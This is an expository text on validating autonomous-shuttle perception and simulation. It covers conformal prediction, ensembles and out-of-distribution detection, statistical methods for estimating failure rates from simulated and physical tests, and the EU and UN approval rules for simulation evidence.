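In an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and compare their outputs. If five networks place a pedestrian at 14 m and a sixth detects none, the disagreement is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data, for example by comparing the network's internal representation of a new image with those of its training images. Neither method is guaranteed to work in every case.

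Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) explain the usual procedure for conformal prediction in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. The developer collects n labelled examples not used in training and sorts the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a target miss rate of α, the developer takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and adds a margin of that size on both sides of each new prediction.

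Suppose the shuttle's developer has 99 images with known pedestrian distances and wants 90% coverage. It takes the 90th smallest error, say 0.6 m, as the margin. When the network estimates 14.0 m, the interval is 13.4 to 14.6 m, and such intervals contain the true distance at least 90% of the time. This holds for any kind of network, even if the errors are not normally distributed.

However, the guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Images from dry days and images from a rainstorm are not exchangeable. The guarantee is also an average, so coverage could be 95% for adults and 60% for children.

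An interval's guarantee also depends on what the interval covers. Ries and colleagues set 90% coverage for each of the four coordinates of a box around an object, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. With fixed-width intervals, they measured whole-box coverage of 72 to 75%. Guaranteeing 90% for the box would require 97.5% for each coordinate. Intervals around detected pedestrians also provide no protection when the network misses a pedestrian.

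### What happens when conditions change

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, applied a related method that does count missed objects. They lowered a camera detector's confidence threshold until the expected share of missed objects was at most 20%. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. In a separate set of bad-weather images, using one threshold for all weather left 25% of objects in fog undetected.

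Calibrating separately for each condition brought the misses back within the budget, but at night it caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a shuttle to drive if it braked for each one. The shuttle would also have to know which condition it was in, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. The method also needs more data for smaller budgets. A 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration images for each condition, even if the detector misses nothing in them.

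Other experiments measure calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and how often it is right. If 70% of the detections with 80% confidence are real, the error for that group is 10 percentage points. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidence of camera and lidar detectors on normal data, then tested them on artificially corrupted data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested ensembles on small images of everyday objects. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated conformal predictions of vehicle paths on traffic below 5 m/s and tested them on faster traffic.

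| Work | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | Calibration error, camera | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | Calibration error, lidar | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | Calibration error, ensemble | 0.7% | 20.6% |
| *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* | Coverage, target 90% | 89.7% | 99.8% |

The ensemble's accuracy fell from 95% to 58%, and its confidence did not fall nearly enough to match. It was still the best method in that comparison, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also finds that ensembles degrade most gradually. In normal conditions, however, Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a higher error for an ensemble of camera detectors (9.1%) than for a single uncalibrated detector (8.6%). Merging the members' bounding boxes tended to group neighbouring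 objects together.

The last row shows that a change in conditions can also make intervals too wide. Fast vehicles follow straighter paths, so they were easier to predict. A developer who has tested only slow traffic cannot know whether the intervals will be too narrow or too wide for fast traffic.

Researchers have tried to correct for such changes. Beemelmanns and colleagues lowered the confidence for unfamiliar inputs, but this only reduced the camera's error on corrupted data from 7.4% to 7.2%. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a minimum coverage for cases where the size of the change has a known limit, but the predictions become less precise. Using this method for the shuttle would require knowing how much rain can change the images. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation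 Shifts* (2025) tested new mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its target in some mixtures, while a worst-case correction always met the target but made the predictions far too cautious.

Out-of-distribution detection worked well for large changes. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, measured how often a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where guessing gives 50%. Their method scored 98.5% in dense fog but only 68% in light fog. Light fog also harmed the network's performance less, so some of these misses may not matter.

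The simplest alternative, averaging the network's uncertainty over the image, did worse than guessing on a set of real images of fog, rain, snow and night. It scored 30% with one network and 45% with another, which means their uncertainty tended to be lower for these images than for familiar ones. The better method scored 99.9% on that set, but it scored the same on another set of driving images that Schmidt and colleagues describe as only a minor change, so an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous.

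### Why a network's confidence does not measure the simulator's error

All these methods assess how a network handles the input it receives. If the simulator leaves out the raindrops on the lens, the network receives a clear image of a pedestrian, and high confidence is justified for that image. Every member of an ensemble may agree, and an out-of-distribution detector may flag nothing. The simulated shuttle detects the pedestrian at 14 m, although the real one might do so only at 11 m. These methods are even less likely to reveal an error in the brake model, because the pedestrian looks the same at 14 m whether the shuttle can brake at 4 m/s² or only at 3 m/s².

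Conformal intervals calibrated on simulator data have the same limitation, because they cover the simulated vehicle's behaviour, which may differ from a real vehicle's. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) used simulated data to predict how accurately a vehicle carries out a manoeuvre, partly because some manoeuvres are too dangerous to test. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the predictor's validity on real roads without real tests.

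A network's confidence can still help expose a bad simulation. The developer can record real pedestrians in the rain, simulate the same scenes and compare the network's confidence in each pair of images. If its confidence is 60% on the real images and 95% on the simulated ones, the simulated rain is too easy for this network. Similar confidence would be encouraging, but the developer would still have to compare detection distances.

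## Estimating real failure rates from simulated and physical tests together

Even if a simulation predicts each encounter correctly, it does not show how often the shuttle will hit somebody in years of service. The most direct way to measure that rate is to drive the shuttle a long way and count the failures.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. A vehicle then completes n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the real rate is below F, the fleet has to drive so far that this probability falls to 1 − C, which gives

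n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the failure rate per mile is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than this, they would have to drive n miles without a death, where n is about 275 million. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

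That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and it would cause about 96 deaths over that distance.

The same formula applies to track tests. Showing that fewer than 1% of the invented shuttle's encounters end in a collision would take 299 runs without a collision. Showing that fewer than 0.1% do would take 2,995 collision-free runs, or about 120 half-days of testing at the Concord experiment's pace of about 25 runs per half-day.

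### Driverless mileage in 2026

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from about 220 million at the end of March. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

This does not settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths and Waymo's published rates group deaths with serious injuries. The evidence for the combined category is strong. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The human benchmark excludes freeways, but the figure of 1.09 covers all US roads, so the two are not directly comparable. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026),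 found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Miles driven on old software are weaker evidence once the software changes, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that such changes can require new evidence. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and installs new driving software every quarter. Even with no deaths, the miles driven on the current version would only show, at 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

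The older miles still provide the developer with some information, since much of the vehicle and its code stays the same. But the formula cannot give them partial weight, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

### Sampling rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run millions of encounters, so it seems well suited to measuring rare failures. The developer first chooses a probability distribution p(x) to describe how often each kind of encounter x occurs in service, where x includes details such as the pedestrian's distance and the road's grip. The developer then draws encounters at random from p, simulates them and calculates the share that fail.

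This is slow when failures are rare. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% still takes about 96 failures, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires nearly a million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The developer draws encounters from another distribution q, which contains more of the dangerous ones, and gives each result a weight to undo the distortion:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

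Here N is the number of runs, and I is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose pedestrians step out very late in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The simulated shuttle hits 20% of these pedestrians and nobody else, so its true failure rate in simulation is 0.02%. In 10,000 ordinary random runs, the developer can expect only 2 failures. If pedestrians instead step out very late in half the runs, the developer can expect 1,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 1,000 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.02%, matching the true rate. Its standard error falls from about 70% of the estimate to 3%.

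The method works badly if q gives too little probability to some encounters that can cause failures. In this example, one unexpected failure in an ordinary encounter would have a weight of about 2 and would double the estimate. If q left out ordinary encounters altogether, the developer would never see that failure. The weights also depend on p. If pedestrians actually step out late in 1 of every 500 encounters, the estimate is half what it should be, however many runs the developer does.

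Nobody knows in advance exactly where a new driving system will fail, so adaptive methods learn from earlier runs. They can update q as results arrive, as long as each result keeps the weight that applied when the developer drew its scenario. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) focuses on adjusting the weighted results instead of choosing new scenarios. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), a related study of overtaking, makes this adjustment by regression. It uses only the most critical variables, because a scenario has too many to adjust for them all.

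### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Some adaptive searches drop the weights and look for as many failures as possible. Sorokin and colleagues found 129 failures per 320 tests this way, but that 40% measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the car fails in real encounters. Many of the failures may also be small variations on one fault.

Such a search is a good way to improve the shuttle, because engineers can fix the faults it finds. Its results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to pick each scenario. Finding no failures does not prove that the rate is low either, because the search may have missed the scenarios in which the shuttle fails. After the engineers have fixed the faults, the developer needs a new sample of scenarios with known probabilities to estimate how often the shuttle still fails.

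### Why more simulated runs do not remove bias

Suppose the developer simulates 10,000 random scenarios and the simulated shuttle fails in 4.0% of them. The 95% margin of sampling error is 0.4 percentage points. With a million runs, it would shrink to 0.04 points. But if the real shuttle fails in 6% of these scenarios, the estimate would still be about 2 points too low, and the larger sample would make the developer more confident in it.

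Conformal prediction calibrated on simulated data has the same problem. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) used 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate 90% regions for a spacecraft's position and orientation. The regions would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to reach 90% coverage on real images. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that the output doesn't reveal such a failure, because the regions still have a plausible size and shape.

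### Correcting the simulated rate with paired tests

The developer can measure the bias by running some scenarios both in simulation and on the track. Suppose it picks 200 scenarios at random and gets these invented results:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the track | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Passes on the track | 2 | 186 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

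In these scenarios, 6.0% of the track runs fail but only 5.0% of the simulated ones, so the simulated rate is 1.0 percentage point too low. The developer adds this difference to the 4.0% failure rate from the 10,000 simulated scenarios and gets a corrected estimate of 5.0%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. In general, with y for a physical result and f for a simulated one (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), the estimate is

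(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ),

where N is the number of simulated scenarios and n the number of pairs. If the pairs are separate from the N simulated scenarios, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 √[Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N].

The difference y − f is +1 in four pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.030. The variance of f is 0.038. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.030/200 + 0.038/10,000), or 2.4 percentage points.

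The 200 physical tests alone would give an estimate of 6.0% with a margin of 3.3 points. The developer would need about 370 physical tests to reduce the margin to 2.4 points without simulation. A million simulated runs would reduce the margin only from 2.43 to 2.40 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

The method of control variates is closely related. It multiplies the simulated results by a factor β before making the correction, so that a less informative simulator has less influence. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best β, the variance of the estimate is

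(1/n) [1 − ρ² N/(N + n)] Var(y),

where ρ is the correlation between physical and simulated results. In the example, ρ is 0.71 and the best β is 0.76, which gives an estimate of 5.2% with a margin of 2.3 points.

### When the gain vanishes

The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same scenarios as the real shuttle. If the 200 pairs always contain 12 physical and 10 simulated failures, and only the overlap changes, the margins are as follows:

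| Failures in both | Correlation | Margin with the simple correction | Margin with control variates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 0.71 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 6 | 0.52 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.43 | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4.4 points | 3.3 points |

The simulator predicts the same overall failure rate in every row. With an overlap of 5, the simple correction is already worse than the 3.3 points from physical tests alone. The correction helps only if the difference y − f varies less than the physical results. Control variates avoid this loss because β approaches zero as the correlation disappears, but their gain also disappears with the correlation.

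Both methods assume that the pairs are a random sample of the scenarios the developer simulates. Suppose the simulator is accurate on dry roads but understates the failure rate by 10 percentage points in rain, which makes up a tenth of the scenarios. Its overall error is then 1 point. If the developer runs all 200 pairs on dry days because dry tests are easier to arrange, the correction will be close to zero and the estimate will stay near 4%.

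Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, developers often prefer to test interesting or dangerous scenarios. They suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling, which requires the developer to know how likely it was to choose each scenario.

Paired correction is less useful when failures are very rare. If the shuttle fails once in 1,000 scenarios, 200 pairs will contain no physical failure 82% of the time. If the shuttle also passes all 200 in simulation, the correction is zero and the formula gives a tiny margin of error based only on the simulated runs. Yet 200 passes on the track show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Paired correction can make an estimate of a few per cent more precise, but it does not remove the need for very high mileage to estimate death rates.

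### Savings in driving and robot tests

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested control variates on real drives, using a simulator that rebuilds each scene from the drive's recording. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm picking up objects, mostly toy kitchen items.

| Work | What the tests measured | Pairs | Correlation | Gain over physical tests alone |
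|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Yang and colleagues | Car's closest distance to another vehicle, junctions | 138 | 0.995 | 83% less variance |
| Luo, Yang and colleagues | Car's closest distance to another vehicle, bends | 75 | Over 0.9 | 70% less variance |
| Luo, Yang and colleagues | Four-legged robot's error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm's score, software trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer physical tests |
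| Badithela and colleagues | Arm's score, general-purpose software, four object positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer physical tests |
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm's score, general-purpose software, three object positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

For the junctions, 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 extra simulations gave an interval as narrow as 807 real drives would have given. This is an impressive reduction in real driving, but each paired simulation started from a recording of its real drive, which probably helps to explain the correlation of 0.995. The result is also for an average distance between vehicles, which is much easier to estimate than a crash rate.

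Luo, Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the four-legged robot's result by training a network to predict the real error from the simulated one. The correlation rose to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs would now be as good as 200 physical tests. But they had used another 50 pairs to train the network, so the total was 195, only five fewer than the 200 physical tests.

The last two rows use the same robot, software and simulator. Leaving out one difficult object position removed the gain, because the remaining positions were easy in both simulated and physical tests, and the simulator could not predict the small differences between them. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation again for each new set of scenarios.

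Badithela and colleagues' intervals have guaranteed coverage even for small samples, provided the sampling is random. Their physical experiment met that condition only approximately, because most of the simulated objects came from a digital library rather than from the 120 or so real ones. To check coverage, they used one simulator as a substitute for reality and compared the intervals with results from 400 held-out cases. Adding simulations could worsen the coverage of the control-variate intervals. The margins calculated for the shuttle have no small-sample guarantee either, and they are rough because they rest on only 12 physical failures.

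*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar paired method for robot arms, with scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting. A developer can also run fewer tests by recording more than pass or fail. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 physical runs. The review also gives an example in which establishing a difference between two robots' software took 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. This is a reason to record the gap in metres in the shuttle tests.

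### Using tests of earlier software

Paired tests are sometimes impossible to obtain, and a new software version has few physical tests. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses older tests to train a network that predicts a test's result from a description of the scenario. It then applies the network to many new scenarios and uses tests of the new version to correct the network's average error. The older tests can make the estimate more precise, but they are not counted as tests of the new version.

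One experiment had 1,000 results for each of five earlier versions of a driving system and 200 for the current one. The method reduced the variance by 38%, making the estimate from those 200 tests as precise as one from about 325 tests without the method. In a second experiment, which used results from the United States to help estimate performance in Germany, the reduction was 15 to 20%. Both experiments measured the software's performance on a computer rather than in a car, so they show that the statistics work but not how much track time a developer would save.

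Testing many versions also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If a developer tests 20 unsafe versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses the testing of successive versions and relates the amount of real data needed to the quality of the simulation. A version whose real failure rate is far below the limit needs fewer real tests than one whose rate is close to it. A good simulator can help find such versions, because a version that fails far less often than the limit in simulation is then more likely to do so in reality.

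### Letting simulators guide the test without trusting them

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids the need for pairs by treating a test as a series of bets. To test the claim that the shuttle fails in 10% of encounters, the developer starts with an imaginary 1 euro and bets that the shuttle fails less often. With one possible stake, each pass multiplies the money by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%. After 32 passes in a row, the developer has more than 20 euros and can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

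Simulators determine only the size and direction of the bets. With half the stake, the same conclusion would take 62 passes, so a simulator that correctly predicts few failures reduces the number of tests needed. A bad simulator leads to losing bets and a wider interval but does not affect the interval's coverage. The developer can also look at the results after every test and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary t-test.

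Across artificial data and tests of three robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the methods Chen and Weng compared, but only 10% narrower with 10 tests or fewer. For some of the robots, the "simulators" were only a range of assumed averages and variances. Much of the gain therefore does not require a detailed simulation. With a deliberately biased set, the average improvement fell to 23% and varied widely.

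### Putting a bound on the reality gap

A developer can instead set a limit on the difference between simulation and reality and add it to the simulated result. If 4.0% of simulated scenarios fail, with a margin of 0.4 points, and the simulator understates the rate by at most 3 points, the real rate is at most 7.4%. The paired tests gave the same upper bound. But the 3 points are an assumption unless the developer has measured them. Chen and Weng point out that such a bound fails if the assumed gap is too small. A cautious assumption makes the bound too wide to be useful.

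*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates the gap between simulated and real results. For each scenario, the method compares batches of real and simulated results and takes the largest difference consistent with both. It then uses these differences to estimate, for example, a value that the gap does not exceed in 90% of scenarios. This would help a developer whose simulator is wrong by 1 point on average but by 10 points in rain.

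Other methods bound the error in the vehicle's simulated motion. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on this error that depends on the system's current state and control command. The limit holds across the whole range of states with a stated probability. If such a limit put the shuttle's real deceleration at no more than 0.2 m/s² below the simulated 4 m/s², the shuttle would need at most 0.42 m more to stop from 8 m/s. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network to represent a similar limit, but it compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, so the limit does not include the detailed simulator's errors.

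Such a bound can cover untested states only with an assumption about how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. The assumption is reasonable for brakes, whose force changes gradually with speed, but hard to defend for a perception network, which may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss them in an almost identical one.

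## Submitting simulation evidence for road-vehicle approval

In the European Union, a national authority must approve the design of a driverless vehicle before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle, a procedure called type approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for the ADS. It covers driverless vehicles that operate in a fixed area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking, and would apply to the invented shuttle. The scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added the technical requirements for lifting that limit, but only for valet parking.

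### What simulation can replace under EU law

The authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and the manufacturer may not replace these with simulation. At speeds up to its maximum, the shuttle would have to brake for a stationary pedestrian dummy and for one crossing its lane at 5 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout.

These tests can cover only a small part of the operational design domain. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions, and must document that the ADS works at every load. Simulation is most useful here. For example, the authority might watch an empty shuttle brake for a dummy and accept simulated results for a half-full shuttle.

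The manufacturer also has to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles in similar services. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although the manufacturer may justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock used for mileage. A hundred shuttles running day and night would need 34 years. A developer therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which demonstrates the death rate on its own.

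### What goes into the simulation handbook

The manufacturer collects its evidence about the toolchain in a document called the simulation handbook. The table shows the main technical contents the regulation requires and what the shuttle's developer could enter, based on the invented results from earlier sections.

| Topic | What the manufacturer documents | Shuttle's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose of the tests and how the results support the safety claim | Whether the shuttle stops short of an adult who steps out 14 m ahead, at up to 8 m/s, on dry, level asphalt in daylight, with any load |
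| Limitations | Modelling assumptions and the limits they impose | No wet roads, slopes or darkness; brakes reach full force at once |
| Data | Origin and quality of the data; calibration procedure | Calibration at 5 m/s, validation at 8 m/s; most brake data come from the supplier |
| Code | Checks for logical and numerical flaws | Simulated braking distance matches the exact answer of 8 m |
| Numerical error | Estimates of errors from time steps, rounding and unfinished iterations | Up to 0.08 m from the exchange between programs |
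| Sensitivity | The parameters with the greatest effect on the result | A 10% shorter detection distance reduces the gap by 1.4 m |
| Validation | Scenarios, metrics, tolerance and results | Tolerance 0.5 m; over five track runs, the simulated gap is on average 0.30 m too large |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and model structure, and its effect on the result | Collision probability between practically 0 and 21% |

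This handbook would not justify approval at 8 m/s. Five track runs are too few to show that the validation error is within the tolerance of 0.5 m. The runs used an empty shuttle, but the scope includes any load. The 21% probability of hitting a pedestrian is also far too high, even as an upper bound.

The regulation requires larger safety margins when the results are more uncertain. The developer could gain a larger margin by lowering the maximum speed to 7.5 m/s. It would also have to test a loaded shuttle or remove passengers from the scope, but removing them would make the simulation useless for a passenger service.

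Some requirements concern repeatability. The manufacturer must keep every version of the toolchain used to produce evidence for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If a model contains random variation, such as in a pedestrian's walking speed, the manufacturer must state how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. Exact repetition would be difficult with a simulator whose results change with the computer's load, even with a fixed seed.

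The manufacturer can't literally meet the requirement to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way outside them. Dry track runs can't ensure this for a wet road, however many there are. The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues is more realistic because they ask for limits beyond which nobody should trust the toolchain.

### What the authority checks

The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It assesses the wider safety argument through spot checks, which should establish that the argument is logical and that the manufacturer's tests cover a reasonable range of scenarios. The credibility assessment determines the conditions in which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence.

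The quality of this review depends on the assessor's expertise. The regulation requires assessors of the safety concept to know two standards, one for hazards caused by faults and one for hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection. It does not specifically require experience in simulation. An assessor without that experience could easily miss that the developer had used the same run for both calibration and validation.

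The manufacturer has to show that its staff who validate and use the toolchain are competent, for example by following a quality-management standard. Under an oddly worded rule, the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on their expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this stops the authority from simply adopting the manufacturer's opinion. But the preceding sentence in the rule bases the decision on the manufacturer's demonstration, so the drafters may have meant that the authority should not overrule the manufacturer.

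After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-critical events without delay and send a yearly report showing that the vehicle's performance in service is consistent with the assessment before approval. The yearly report should reveal whether the shuttle's real gaps are much smaller than the simulated ones.

### The Joint Research Centre's guidance

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues in 2024. Following it is voluntary for manufacturers, but an authority can treat it as one acceptable way of complying. The guidance divides the credibility assessment into management, analysis, verification and validation.

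Management covers versions, data, staff and records. Each release of the toolchain should come with a document that states its intended use, its assumptions, the checks done and the range in which the team validated it. Staff should know how to recognise unrealistic results and report results to decision makers. The guidance includes scales for several of these items. On the staff scale, an engineering or science degree earns level 1, and long experience with that simulation earns level 4.

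The scale for new releases gives the highest level to a toolchain that is nearly identical to its predecessor. This is a reasonable measure of how much old evidence still applies, but an improvement can lower the score. For example, if the shuttle's developer replaced its brake model with one in which the force builds up over 0.3 s, the release score might fall even though the simulation had become more accurate. The developer should explain the lower score and repeat the affected validation runs.

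Analysis begins with the role that the simulation will play in approval. Ciuffo and colleagues describe four levels, which they adapted from work on rotorcraft:

| Level | Role of the simulation | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. De-risking | Development and familiarisation; earns no certification credit | Finding software faults before a day on the track |
| 2. Critical point analysis | Exploring behaviour and selecting physical tests | Finding the load that leaves the smallest gap, then testing it on the track |
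| 3. Partial credit | Replacing some physical tests, with others still necessary | Simulating intermediate loads after testing the shuttle empty and full |
| 4. Full credit | Replacing physical certification tests | Accepting simulated braking for a pedestrian without any track runs |

The regulation would prohibit the level 4 example, because braking for a pedestrian is one of the mandatory physical tests. Simulation could still receive full credit for a test that is not mandatory, but the shuttle's developer can aim for at most partial credit for the approval as a whole.

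The manufacturer then considers how much harm an error in the toolchain could cause. The guidance recommends either NASA's matrix of influence and consequence or the method in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Under ISO 26262, engineers ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the vehicle's software or fail to reveal one, and how likely they are to notice. If the shuttle's simulator could hide a braking fault that no other test would catch, the toolchain needs the most demanding qualification. If track tests would almost certainly expose the fault, the standard recommends no particular qualification. Physical tests that cover the same faults therefore reduce the evidence needed about the tool.

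The guidance recommends verifying and validating a simulation only over the range in which the vehicle will operate. A shuttle limited to city streets does not need a vehicle model validated at motorway speeds. The guidance also recommends using the most detailed sensor models for tests in which perception is critical.

### Stating overall credibility

Ciuffo and colleagues offer two ways to summarise the evidence. One is a chart based on an older, eight-factor version of the NASA scale. The other is Sandia's PCMM, which they reduce to the lowest, average and highest of its six scores. In both cases, the manufacturer scores its toolchain and compares the result with a target. It has to justify that target and agree it with the technical authority.

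The three PCMM numbers do not show which element is weak, so a developer should include all six scores in the handbook.

The PCMM also provides no practical way to judge data collection or toolchain management, both of which the EU regulation covers, so Ciuffo and colleagues say manufacturers must supplement it with other methods. The NASA chart is more convenient for an EU application because it already has factors for data and management and displays every score. Neither method has a pass mark that guarantees approval.

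### UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance

The UN develops vehicle rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 Agreement can recognise each other's type approvals, so one approval can allow a vehicle to be sold in several markets. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries develop global technical regulations and then decide how to put them into national law.

UN Regulation 171 belongs to the first agreement. It covers systems that help with steering, braking and other driving tasks, but under the regulation "the responsibility remains with the driver". Its annex on virtual toolchains follows largely the same credibility principles as the EU regulation, including those on scope, numerical error, validation and uncertainty.

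Unlike the shuttle, a driver-assistance system relies on a human driver, so a simulation of it may predict the car's movement perfectly and still be wrong about whether the driver notices a warning in time. Driver-in-the-loop tests, in which a person sits in a driving simulator, can help, but the developer then has to consider whether people behave in the simulator as they do on the road.

### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

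In June 2026, UN bodies voted on two rules for self-driving vehicles: Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 Agreement. Their technical requirements are closely aligned, but they differ in legal status.

The UN added the global regulation to its register on 24 June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the regulation's supporters. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

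Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. They therefore have until the end of January 2027 to object, and no manufacturer can obtain an approval under the regulation before then.

Both rules rely on three main kinds of evidence: the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. A safety case is an assurance case that links the manufacturer's safety claims to evidence and assumptions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that one of the drafting group's chairs contrasted this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer must test its vehicle in simulation, on a track and in real traffic.

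A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Separate documentation matters when a developer uses several toolchains. The shuttle's developer, for example, might test braking with a toolchain based on object lists and detection with another that simulates camera images. A single description of both could easily suggest that one simulation has both validated brakes and validated images.

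*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft global regulation, authorities would judge whether the test environments and evidence are suitable. They could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. An EU simulation handbook, which covers numerical error, validation and uncertainty, should supply much of the evidence about the toolchain, but the manufacturer would still have to show how each simulated result supports a claim in the safety case.

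UN experts are also writing guidance on both rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that puts explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, including the parts on simulation credibility. This guidance may affect developers as much as the regulations do, because assessors can interpret general requirements differently.

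### ISO/PAS 34506

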